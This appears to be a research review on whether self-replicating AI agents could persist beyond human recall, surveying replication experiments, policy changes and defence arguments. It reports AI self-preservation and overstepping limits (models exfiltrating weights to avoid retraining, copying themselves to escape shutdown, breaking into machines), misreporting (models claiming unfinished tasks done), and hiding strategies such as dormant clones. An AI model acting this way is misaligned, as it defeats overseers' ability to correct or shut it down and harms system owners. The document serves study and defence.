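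Repair matters even if nobody is trying to shut the copies down. Machines crash, accounts expire and providers restart their servers. If a hundred copies each have a one-in-ten chance of failing in any month and nothing replaces them, about 28 are left after a year. The agents of 2023 were very bad at keeping themselves running. When Kinniment and colleagues asked one to make sure that its harness would always restart after a failure, it set up a restart script that pointed to the wrong place, then tried to test the script by killing the harness. This would have ended the agent if the real harness hadn't been running elsewhere. Two years later, METR still expected that over the following six months agents would fail more often than not at setting up a model server "that is robust to hardware failures".

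If an agent copies itself perfectly and doesn't adapt, every copy has the same weaknesses. If all the copies get in through one software flaw, a patch shuts them out of every machine that installs it. If they all contact the same server, defenders can look for that traffic. Such an agent might spread fast and then collapse within days. To last, it has to find another way in after the old one closes. This is harder than copying because the defenders choose when and how the situation changes.

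Resistance to removal includes hiding, spreading across machines with different owners, and keeping backups where a search is unlikely to find them. A population of agents might earn enough to cover its costs, repair itself and even improve, yet still depend on one cloud company that could close all its accounts within hours. An agent that hides very well but has no income might remain undetected only until the stolen machine it runs on is scrapped.

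People can supply some of what an agent lacks. A criminal gang could pay its bills in return for a share of the proceeds, and an enthusiast could restart it whenever it crashed. Such an agent would not be self-maintaining in the strict sense, and the police could arrest its helpers. But defenders might find it about as hard to remove as a self-maintaining one, so tests of an agent working alone can underestimate how long it would last with human help.

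### Full adaptation and selection

Segerie puts his point of no return at "ARA with full adaptation", meaning an agent that can hide successfully and resist shutdown. He gives a 60 per cent probability that such an agent would start an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. He thinks early versions with incomplete adaptation would probably be "very dumb" and that society could stop them if they became disruptive enough, although he is unsure how competently it would respond.

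Several of his reasons for thinking the full version unkillable are about files. The model would already be on file-sharing networks, and individuals could download and relaunch it even if every cloud provider restarted its machines. These reasons support the persistence claim, and they depend on people choosing to relaunch the model. His other reason is about the agent, which could hibernate on local computers and "only needs to persist in one place to spread again". This supports the self-maintenance claim, but it assumes that the agent can spread from wherever it persists. A copy on a disconnected laptop would persist but could not spread.

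For Segerie, selection turns survival into loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how copies that are better at evading detection, making money or resisting interference would outcompete and replace the rest. Nobody would have to design an AI that wanted to survive, since the ones that happened to behave that way would be the ones left. Segerie adds that selection would act on goals as well as abilities, and mentions that an AI might play dead to avoid elimination.

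Selection of this kind needs copies that differ, pass on their differences, and survive at different rates because of them. An agent that only reinstalls the same weights would meet these conditions only by accident. One that retrains itself, or rewrites its harness and passes the new version to its copies, could meet all of them. Even then, the direction of selection is less certain than Segerie suggests. Defenders remove the copies they notice, so selection might favour agents that take little, cause no visible harm and stay small. Such a population would be hard to eradicate, but very different from the takeover he expects selection to produce eventually.

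### Two exercises about rogue AI

AI policy people have played through situations of this kind, including in an exercise in Washington, D.C., that started from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. By one participant's account, the players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials, and the AI in the game went rogue so openly that they could not have hoped for a clearer warning. They shut it down internationally and unplugged all the servers, but this took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost, because the AI would find a way to expand its power again through trickery, hacking or some means they had not thought of.

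Changing one assumption at a time shows where this conclusion comes from. If only a file had survived on those few computers, with nothing running, the players would have had a dangerous object to find, but nothing else would have happened until somebody started it. If the survivor had been a running agent about as capable as a competent human criminal, it would have had a handful of machines, no cloud to expand into and the world's governments searching for it. Most players would presumably have thought they had a good chance of stopping it. If the survivor had been a superintelligence that could not copy itself, running on a single networked computer, it could still have talked people into helping it, and the players would have had almost the same reasons for despair.

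So the outcome depends mostly on the assumption that the AI is superintelligent. Persistence accounts for something surviving, and self-maintenance accounts for it staying hidden for a few months. The scenario also assumes that a superintelligence can run in a few ordinary hiding places, which may be the least plausible part if the strongest models need data centres. The players had also switched off every other AI that might have helped them find it. The exercise gives a reason to fear a hidden superintelligence, but it provides little evidence about whether a weaker agent could be recalled once loose.

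The research organisation RAND ran a better-documented exercise four times in 2025, with different players each time and fifty in total. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that the participants played senior American officials advising the president. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now spreading through digital systems worldwide. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent.

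Their reason was the extent of the spread, which the script had set, so the exercise gives no evidence that agents could reach so many systems. It is more useful for showing what the players thought the government lacked. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down selected systems but doubted that the United States could do it. According to Smith and colleagues, the players asked for ways to identify, track and turn off compromised machines, and for a plan written before the crisis. A government could fill those gaps, so the near-impossibility in the game resulted partly from poor preparation.

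### Whether defenders could stop every copy

The main objection to this view is that people control the processors, power and networks that every running agent needs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases an emergency plan on this fact. It lists data centres, networks, power, factories and robots as things an advanced AI would depend on to operate globally. Defenders who cannot find the agent can still cut off what it depends on, starting with targeted isolation and going as far as shutting down power in the worst cases.

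This is surely right in principle, but the broad measures harm everyone else too. Segerie writes that stopping the internet would in effect starve the cities, because the world's logistics depend on it. A threat to switch off everything is credible only if the agent would do more harm than the shutdown. Against any less harmful agent, the defenders have to know which machines to switch off.

Supporters of the view reply that stopping most copies is not enough. David Krueger, an AI researcher, writes in a comment about rogue AI already on the loose that people cannot stop it from improving itself or taking over "unless we can track down or contain all the copies". Suppose a search removes 99 per cent of a thousand running copies, leaving ten. If those ten survived by luck, a second search of the same quality would have about a 90 per cent chance of catching them all. But if they survived because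 the search method does not work on them, repeating it would achieve nothing. The reply is strong when copies differ in how well they hide and the defenders have only one method, but weak when the copies are all alike or the defenders learn from every copy they catch.

Krueger's phrase allows for containing the copies instead of removing them. Gruetzemacher likewise accepts that an AI may survive in a contained state for a while, as long as it cannot operate freely. Containment is a lower bar than removal, since a few copies confined to machines without a network connection would prevent anyone from proving that the agent was gone but could not grow. The difficulty comes when people want to use their networks again. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial AI might leave dormant clones on scattered devices and start again once the restrictions ease, so he wants defenders to eliminate the threat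 before they relax containment.

A dormant clone is somewhere between a running agent and a stored file. It does almost nothing, so defenders have little activity to notice. Unlike weights stored offline, it can wake without human help, but only if its machine still has power and nobody has wiped or replaced that machine. Some machines go years without being wiped or replaced, particularly neglected office servers and industrial equipment. Most of those could wake a small program but not run a large model, so the clone would still have to find a suitable processor after waking.

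## The view that neither is a point of no return by itself

People who hold either of the two previous views expect the irreversible event to be very bad, but sceptics question this. They can grant that some copy of a leaked file will always exist, and even that nobody will ever remove the last running agent. They reject premise 3 of the point-of-no-return argument, that later defence cannot keep the harm tolerable.

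### Irreversible, catastrophic, and both

Here, an event counts as irreversible if nobody can end what it started. The 2023 leak of LLaMA was irreversible because Meta could not get the weights back, but no catastrophe followed.

"Catastrophic" describes the size of the harm. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, uses the word for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. A hosted agent might in principle do that much harm by disabling a country's hospitals for a week, and the attack would still end once the agent's provider stopped answering its requests. (The dead would stay dead, but nothing would be left at large to kill anyone else.)

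The point-of-no-return argument requires an event that is both irreversible and damaging on that scale, such as the escape of self-maintaining agents that defenders could never remove and that kept causing such damage.

### Living with what nobody can eradicate

*Personality self-replicators*, an essay from early 2026, compares agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, to computer viruses, which people have lived with since the 1980s but never eradicated. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, hold everything that distinguishes one such agent from another. The agent can copy these files to a rented server, install OpenClaw there and start a second instance. The model that both instances call stays with its provider.

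The essay describes several ways to stop a population of these agents. Hosting companies can shut down their servers, model providers can refuse their requests, financial companies can block their transactions, and security researchers can look for flaws in the harness. These measures should work against an agent that runs on an ordinary server and calls one company's model, but much less well against one that hides its servers and can switch to an open-weight model. According to the essay, the agents are still unlikely to threaten human survival. It compares them to viruses, which "aren't a civilizational risk" but cause people to lose money, time and trust. It predicts similar harm from loose agents through scams, phishing, spam and the use of other people's computing power.

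The essay makes an exception for agents that copy their own weights, arguing that only a model advanced enough to threaten a takeover could do so. Later experiments weaken that argument. The Qwen model that copied itself in the tests by Air and colleagues has only 27 billion weights and runs on one processor. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimate that models of about that size or smaller may be months away from spreading across household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. If models this weak can copy their own weights, an outbreak of weight-copying agents could also be only a nuisance.

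Zhou and Freeman, who wrote for Anthropic's red team, expect such a replicator to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. They also think it may spread slowly, with its population taking days to double. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to harden systems against replicators but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". This advice is close to the sceptics' position because it treats a permanent population of agents as something people would have to manage.

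Managing a permanent threat takes continual work. Rohlf (2024), a critic of doomsday predictions about AI, recalls in *AI Replication* that early internet worms could reach a double-digit percentage of the machines online within hours. In his account, worms became rarer partly because software became harder to exploit, patches arrived sooner, and organised teams learned to neutralise outbreaks as they happened. Another reason he gives is that spies and criminals found better uses for the flaws that worms relied on, and came to prefer stealth to a noisy outbreak. This reason might not apply to an agent that spreads in order to survive, because it may have no better use for a flaw.

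How much harm counts as tolerable is also unclear. Sourbut puts the yearly cost of computer crime at trillions of dollars, which is more than Anthropic's threshold for a catastrophe. People put up with it partly because it consists of many small losses, which banks, insurers and companies absorb separately. Near-identical agents might not spread their damage so evenly. If they all acted in the same week, a total that people could have absorbed over a year might be a disaster.

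### The share-of-compute argument

Sceptics also argue that loose agents would be far weaker than their opponents, roughly like a criminal gang in a country with a working police force. AI systems need processors, and companies and governments own most of the best ones. If loose agents held 10,000 data-centre processors and everyone else held ten million (both figures are invented), the agents would have about 0.1 per cent of the total. Their opponents could run far more copies of models at least as good, and use them to find software flaws first, watch networks and trace payments.

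Evidence on the supply of processors mostly supports this view. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have processors suitable for the models they tested, though they expect that fraction to grow. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the security expert Watkins says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because it needs too many resources.

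There are also limits to how much computing power an agent could buy. Rohlf thinks an agent could earn enough from honest online work to keep running and even to fine-tune its model, but probably not to train a new one. Crime might bring in enough money for that. He puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million and cites estimates that North Korea stole between $600 million and $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022. He writes that a steady income from ransomware could in theory pay for training, but would also attract the police.

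However, a small share today may not stay small. A population that doubles every three days grows from one copy to about a million in 60 days, so even Zhou and Freeman's slow replicator could outpace most governments. The share stays small only if something limits how many machines the agents can both get into and run on. That limit may be high for household devices, but each device may have little computing power. A million TV boxes might run a million copies of a small model, but they could not easily combine to run a large one.

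Relative power also matters more for some harms than for others. An AI that wanted to take over would have to overcome everyone else's systems, so a share of 0.1 per cent is reassuring. It is not reassuring for harms that need only one running copy, such as help in making a pathogen. The other 99.9 per cent protects people only if its owners use enough of it for defence, though much of it is serving customers, and if their own AI systems are trustworthy. If those systems are not trustworthy, they are probably a bigger problem than a small loose population.

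### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their rules

Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat replication as an automatic reason for stronger safeguards. The reasons they gave matter in judging whether they still fear it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. A model that showed "autonomous replication in the lab" needed ASL-3 safeguards, including enough security to make its weights hard for criminals to steal. To meet this threshold, the model had to pass at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as a pass. One of the five sample tasks was to build a simple worm that spread between almost undefended test machines and kept working after the evaluators had shut down the first two machines and cancelled the access keys found there. The worm was a hosted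 agent that made its decisions by calling Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could have cut it off.

The threshold therefore did not test whether anyone could recall a loose agent. Anthropic wrote that the tests assumed no human was trying to stop the model, and that this "limits the risk significantly". Its early guess at ASL-4 included a model that could avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely but that people could still stop with "focused human intervention". Systems that could survive long-term against concerted human resistance might rank above ASL-4. Only those systems fit the self-maintenance claim, and Anthropic did not try to define safeguards for them.

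In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold with a checkpoint. A model that could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks would now prompt further testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically require those safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3.

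This judgement concerns a modest level of ability and leaves open whether people could remove a more capable agent. An appendix to the same document still mentions that autonomous systems might earn money and use it to run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations".

The 2024 change also narrowed what the safeguards were for. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the new version, points out that the old policy referred to "containment", which was supposed to cover a model copying itself out as well as a thief stealing it, while the new one referred only to security. The critique concedes that the old ASL-3 measures did not really deal with a model's own attempts to escape, so the change mostly removed a stated intention.

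According to Air and colleagues, version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds entirely. This was a small change, because the 2025 table of thresholds already covered only weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Replication remained mainly as something the checkpoint might warn of.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite as a whole. The company often could not tell whether a model had definitely passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. These reasons apply to thresholds of almost any kind. Neither the announcement nor Anthropic's summaries of the three updates that followed, up to May, mention replication.

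Air and colleagues report that version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer holds up the release of a model. Because they give no reason for the move, it is poor evidence of what OpenAI believes about recall.

In its stated reasons, Anthropic does not deny that a loose agent could be permanent, nor does it quite say that replication is the wrong thing to measure. In the 2024 reason, it in effect admitted that it had set the bar too low. Sceptics can fairly cite this as a judgement that a little replicating ability is tolerable, but not as a judgement about agents that can survive determined opposition. Zhou and Freeman published their warning less than eight months after version 3.0, so people at Anthropic still expected that replicators might be permanent after the company dropped replication from the thresholds.

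### Whether a nuisance would stay one

The comparison with viruses is weaker than it seems because ordinary malware has only the abilities its author gave it. A program written to encrypt files will not find a new way in after a patch or work out how to run a scam, but an AI agent can look for another flaw or another source of money. Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator could work out how to use unfamiliar devices by itself, and in their tests a model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

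*Personality self-replicators* adds that a population could adapt even if no single agent were very clever. The files that define an OpenClaw agent are easy to alter, split and combine, so versions that spread well could multiply without anyone retraining a model. According to the essay, defenders would have a good chance of suppressing a population before this process gets going, but a much worse chance afterwards.

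Rohlf replies that defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws, and he expects them to gain much more than attackers do. That is plausible for a large company that can install a repair within days, but less so for an off-brand TV box whose maker has stopped issuing updates. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators to spread on cheap, insecure devices. Rohlf also thought replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no AI system in 2024 could find and exploit flaws well enough. Air and colleagues have since shown models finding and exploiting flaws in simple targets. Rohlf's point about the cost of training does not depend on his forecast.

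Sceptics also have to say how long the harm will stay tolerable. Suppose a population of agents costs the world $1 billion a year, which is a nuisance. If the cost doubles every year, it reaches $256 billion after eight years, which is within the range that Anthropic calls catastrophic. Defences will improve too, so the cost might just as well fall. But if nobody can remove the agents, nobody can reverse the decision to tolerate them if the forecast turns out to be wrong. The agents might also become more dangerous without doing any research, because those that can switch models could adopt better open-weight ones as they are published.

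Small outbreaks could also help defenders, though that is hardly a reason to welcome them. The essay suggests that OpenClaw-like agents may serve as a rehearsal for larger threats, and hosting companies, model providers and banks would learn which of their measures work. This is a good reason to prepare for such an outbreak.

Loose agents could also do lasting damage by making a later pause in AI development impossible to enforce. If governments agreed to pause because the next generation of models looked too dangerous, they could try to enforce the agreement by inspecting the companies and data centres that train the leading models. But self-maintaining agents might continue to improve AI on scattered machines, or offer their services to a country that wanted to cheat. Governments might also refuse to pause at all, for fear of needing stronger models to fight the loose agents. People would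 then have lost the option of stopping, even if no AI had taken over anything and the agents did little day-to-day harm.

A sceptic can reply that if loose agents have too small a share of compute to train a new leading model, a pause on large training runs would still stop most of what governments were worried about. But the agents' share of total AI power stays small partly because companies keep building data centres and better models. During a long pause, the companies would stop improving their models while the agents might not, so the agents could gain ground even if they progressed slowly.

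How much the lost option matters depends on how likely a pause was. If governments would never have agreed to one, losing the option makes no difference. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that governments would want a pause and manage to enforce it, and that a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Losing the option then adds one percentage point to the overall risk, on top of the harm the agents do through scams and stolen computing power.

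## Can an agent today keep itself running without help?

Loose agents could force such choices on governments only if they lasted. To last, an agent needs compute, an income (unless it steals its machines), and the ability to repair itself, adapt and resist removal. Since late 2024, several groups have tested whether agents can meet some of these needs. The agents have improved a great deal, but in every experiment the researchers supplied something that a loose agent would have to get for itself.

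### Copying with permission

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had crossed the self-replication red line. They put each model in a harness, gave it access to the copy's destination, and told it to replicate. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, produced a separate running copy in 50 per cent of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, did so in 90 per cent. The agents could also copy themselves to avoid a shutdown. In the team's follow-up work in 2025, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

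*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the first Fudan system did not meet METR's threshold for ARA. It accepts that the system copied its weights and harness and changed its approach after errors, and that the team succeeded where OpenAI's own tests had failed. This seems fair. The models did more than copy files, which any backup program can do on a disk it is allowed to write to; they also got the copies running. But the researchers owned the hardware, and nobody searched for the copies afterwards.

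*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests the parts of replication separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining weights, getting them running on new machines, obtaining money or compute, and keeping access to machines for long periods. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups, and on the hardest versions of nine of them.

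That score is generous because a model passes if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. An agent that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts has a slightly better than even chance of passing. This is a reasonable way to look for early signs of an ability, but an uncontrolled agent may not get ten attempts if its first failure alerts somebody.

The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and sending cryptocurrency. They also talked some simulated people into giving them money. They failed completely at the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity document. They also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up agents that would keep running. The AI Security Institute expected better image generators to help with the identity check.

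Some models reported finishing tasks they had not started, and others refused to continue when they noticed they were in a simulation, so the scores may understate the models' abilities. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. They did not claim that a model that passed every part could combine them.

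### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested breaking in and copying together. In the basic version, the agent and its target ran in two containers, isolated environments that behave like separate computers. The target held a web application with one easy weakness and no defences. The researchers named the target in a prompt and told the agent to break in, find login details and install a working copy of a model and its harness. The agent had to find the weakness and work out the installation by itself.

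The researchers' milestones make it possible to see how often an agent moved a file without getting a model to run:

| Model directing the agent | Runs without a refusal | Runs in which the weights reached the target | Runs in which the new model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
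| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Claude Opus 4.5 copied the weights to the target in 32 runs, but in 26 of those the target ended up with about 119 gigabytes of weights and no model that responded. Opus 4.6, released about three months later, nearly always got a model responding once it had copied the weights. Qwen3.6-27B still often failed to do so, leaving only inert weights in 11 of its 27 transfers.

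The Claude models were installing the 122-billion-weight Qwen model, while Qwen3.6-27B was installing itself, a much smaller file. Air and colleagues are therefore comparing agents with different tasks when they say that Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, which also succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. The samples are also small enough that, with 16 successes in 48 runs, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 22 and 47 per cent.

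The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 drops to 72 per cent, Qwen3.6-27B to 27 per cent and GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time, to 15 per cent. Excluding refusals is reasonable when measuring ability, and anyone who has an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The agent broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there, and each new copy did the same to the next machine. Each target had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment. They had configured each machine so that the name in the prompt led to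 the next one, so the agent did not have to find its own targets.

This chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but not how often it would succeed. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 per cent on the first step, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. The targets differed, so the decline doesn't prove that copies get worse. At these rates, an agent with one attempt at each step would complete all three about once in a thousand tries.

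But a loose agent could often try again. An agent that succeeds in a third of its attempts needs three on average, and a replication took between 30 and 60 minutes. The researchers compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one copy would become more than 16 million in a day, so the agents would run out of suitable machines long before ten days had passed. The supply of machines would therefore limit their spread, and the experiment did not measure that supply. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers that have the right processors and that an agent can reach and break into.

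### A week inside a simulated company

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) made their agent find its own targets. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices, and planted at least one weakness on each. The agent started on one machine without knowing the network's layout or the other machines' weaknesses. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single A100 GPU. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

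On average the agent took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62 per cent of the network. In some runs the copying reached a seventh generation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the success rates of individual attempts at about 80 per cent for detecting a weakness, 53 per cent for exploiting it and 88 per cent for the copying that followed, which multiply to about 37 per cent for a complete attack. The worm did better than that because it had many copies, and others could retry a machine after one had failed. This gives some support to the self-maintenance claim.

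The worm also got much of its compute from machines it captured. Copies on machines with a suitable processor ran the model and answered requests from the other copies. At the start, the researchers provided processors outside the network to represent an earlier stage of the outbreak, and the work gradually moved to the captured machines.

Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm, because the survivors would share out the work and could reinfect cleaned machines. This is too strong, because if defenders disabled every machine running the model, the remaining copies would have no model to call, like a hosted agent whose provider has cut it off. The claim also describes how the worm was meant to work and was not tested. The network had ordinary logging but no active defence, and nobody tried to remove the worm during its seven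 days.

The evidence on adaptation is stronger. The worm exploited three flaws made public after the model's training ended, using published security advisories that its harness retrieved. It sometimes also rewrote its own code to get past local security controls, without being told to. Patches have been enough to interrupt traditional worms such as WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, but this one might find another way to spread.

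Much of that ability came from the harness. The researchers gave it a memory of earlier findings, a check against repeating failed plans, a library of guidance, and ready-made tools for the copying steps, because small models lose track of long tasks without these. The need for a harness is only a limited safeguard, because a harness is software that spreads with the agent, and a criminal would have to write a good one only once. Guan and colleagues have withheld theirs for this reason, and other researchers will have to apply for access to repeat the work.

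They also deliberately left out features for hiding the worm or making it hard to remove. The experiment might therefore understate what a determined criminal could build, but it overstates how far this worm would get at a company with a competent security team.

### Household devices

Zhou and Freeman ran several experiments in support of their October warning, but none showed a model copying itself from one real household device to another. The fullest account outside Anthropic is *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 量子位. It explains that in the hardware test, the small model Qwen3.5-9B was installing a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen succeeded on eight of nine types of machine, which ranged from a small developer board to a PC with a powerful graphics card. Success here means that the agent can use unfamiliar machines once it has access to them.

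In another experiment, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes at $55 each. No single box has enough memory for a large model, so they split one with 26 billion weights across all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word). At that speed, a 500-token command takes about 21 minutes. An agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to copy itself would need about three days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that such a population would take days to double.

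The researchers did the dividing and installing themselves, so the boxes show only that cheap hardware can run a model of this size. They also calculated that Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, could have run about 133,000 copies of the model at once. According to 量子位, together they would have had roughly the computing power of 40 H100 processors. That is enough for a lot of spam and fraud but trivial beside what AI companies own, which supports the sceptics' argument about shares of compute.

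The experiment closest to self-replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet. In four of five trials, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, found the machines, got into them and installed a working model on all eight. In the fifth trial, it succeeded on seven. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole cycle.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes how much help GLM-5.2 had. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that this makes the result an upper bound on success in the real world. GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server. The model it installed was again Llama 3.1 8B. If somebody had switched off the server, the spread would presumably have stopped, because models of that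 size still make mistakes when they have to carry out all the steps in sequence, and eight machines would have been left running a small model with nothing to direct it.

The warning that small replicators may be months away therefore depends on a forecast, which Zhou and Freeman call rough. They expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. Even if they are right, that model would be able to spread between devices that require no login, and they would still have to show that it could get into protected ones.

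In a further test, when Qwen3.5-9B got stuck on unfamiliar hardware, the researchers' software started a fresh agent and gave it the notes of the one that had failed. Success rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones, although nobody had changed the weights. Letting the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, apparently because it couldn't produce useful questions. Segerie's argument about selection requires copies that differ and pass on their differences, and text files turn out to be an easy way to do this. However, the notes made the agents better at installing models, and the test didn't reward them for surviving.

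### Whether an agent has to be told

In all the main experiments, researchers told the agent to replicate. Air and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a model can copy itself) from propensity (whether it tries), and they tested only capability. They cite other studies on propensity. In one, more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. In another, Claude 3 Opus tried to get its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents which said that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent without those documents. The AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

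*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from February 2026, also includes tests of replication under threat of termination. Such a threat may give a model a reason to copy itself, but whether the copy would survive a search is a separate question.

Propensity matters a lot for the chance that an agent escapes by itself, but less once people are willing to launch one deliberately. In Palisade's four-machine chain, a single instruction was enough, because each copy gave the next one both the weights and the original prompt, which included the order to replicate.

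### Planted weaknesses and missing defenders

Critics of the experiments mostly object that the tests were too easy for the agents. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly considered Palisade's test environments weakly defended. According to The Dispute Index, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that Anthropic's experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections.

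Kurtzer is right about hacking, because getting into a device without a login doesn't require it. He is also right about self-replication in the strict sense, because GLM-5.2 installed another model. His claim of "no agency" is harder to defend, because GLM-5.2 had to find machines, move large files and get a model working, and weaker models failed at the same task in the same setup. Zhou and Freeman had disclosed the main simplifications in their post, and the news coverage did not hide them either. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) mentions near the top that Anthropic had removed some security steps.

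Air and colleagues concede that their targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and kept login details in places where real applications rarely do. They argue that the kinds of weakness they planted turn up regularly in real software, that hacking ability is advancing anyway, and that their main contribution is what happens after a break-in. They note that Anthropic's Mythos model had already found real flaws and escaped from a test environment, though it did not copy its weights. They also did not tune the models or harnesses, so a more determined group could probably get higher rates. Guan and colleagues similarly accept that a network of only vulnerable machines is artificial, but say that outdated and badly configured machines are common in companies.

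These replies deal reasonably well with the objection about planted weaknesses. If models can find flaws in real systems, planting some to save time does little harm. The replies don't answer the objection about missing defenders, because no other research fills that gap. An agent that gets better at breaking in won't necessarily get better at staying in while somebody looks for it, and it may well become easier to detect as it tries more machines.

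Bonifacic (2026), in the Engadget article *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. Worms have spread on their own for decades, but a program that can read recent security advisories and act on them is more novel.

### What is still untested

The table sorts the experiments by the five parts of self-maintenance. "Supplied" means that the researchers provided the thing themselves.

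| Study | Compute | Income | Repair | Adaptation | Resistance to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 and 2025 | Supplied | Untested | Untested | Partly shown: recovered from errors | Partly shown: copied itself to avoid a shutdown, with no search afterwards |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Partly shown, on simulated cloud services | Partly shown: got money from simulated people, failed identity checks | Partly shown: struggled to set up lasting agents | Untested | Partly shown: weak at keeping access |
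| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Partly shown: captured machines that the researchers had pointed out | Untested | Untested | Partly shown: a different weakness at each step | Untested |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Partly shown: first processors supplied, later ones captured | Untested, because it stole compute | Partly shown: ran for a week, but nobody removed copies | Shown, with a harness built for the purpose | Untested; hiding left out on purpose |
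| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | Partly shown: spread to open machines, with the directing model on a supplied server | Untested | Supplied: the researchers' software restarted failed agents | Partly shown: new hardware, inherited notes | Untested |

The self-maintenance claim depends most on the last column, but nobody tried to shut the agent down in any of the three 2026 experiments. Researchers have done even less to test whether an agent can earn an income, though an agent that steals its machines can do without an income.

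A better test would start an agent, with its own weights, on one machine in a closed network of several thousand. As on the real internet, most of the machines would be well maintained and only a few would have suitable processors. The researchers would not plant weaknesses or name targets. After the first day, they would switch off the starting machine and withdraw any other help, while professional defenders with their usual tools tried to remove every copy. Machines would break down and receive patches at normal rates, and the test would run for months. The researchers should also release a conventional worm into an identical network to see how much difference the AI makes.

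The main thing to measure is whether defenders remove copies faster than the copies multiply. If a copy makes a new one every two days on average, the defenders have to find and remove copies in less than two days on average for the population to shrink. The average could be misleading near the end, because the last surviving copies may be the ones that hide best. In a closed network, unlike in the real world, the researchers can inspect every machine from outside and count the copies that the defenders missed.

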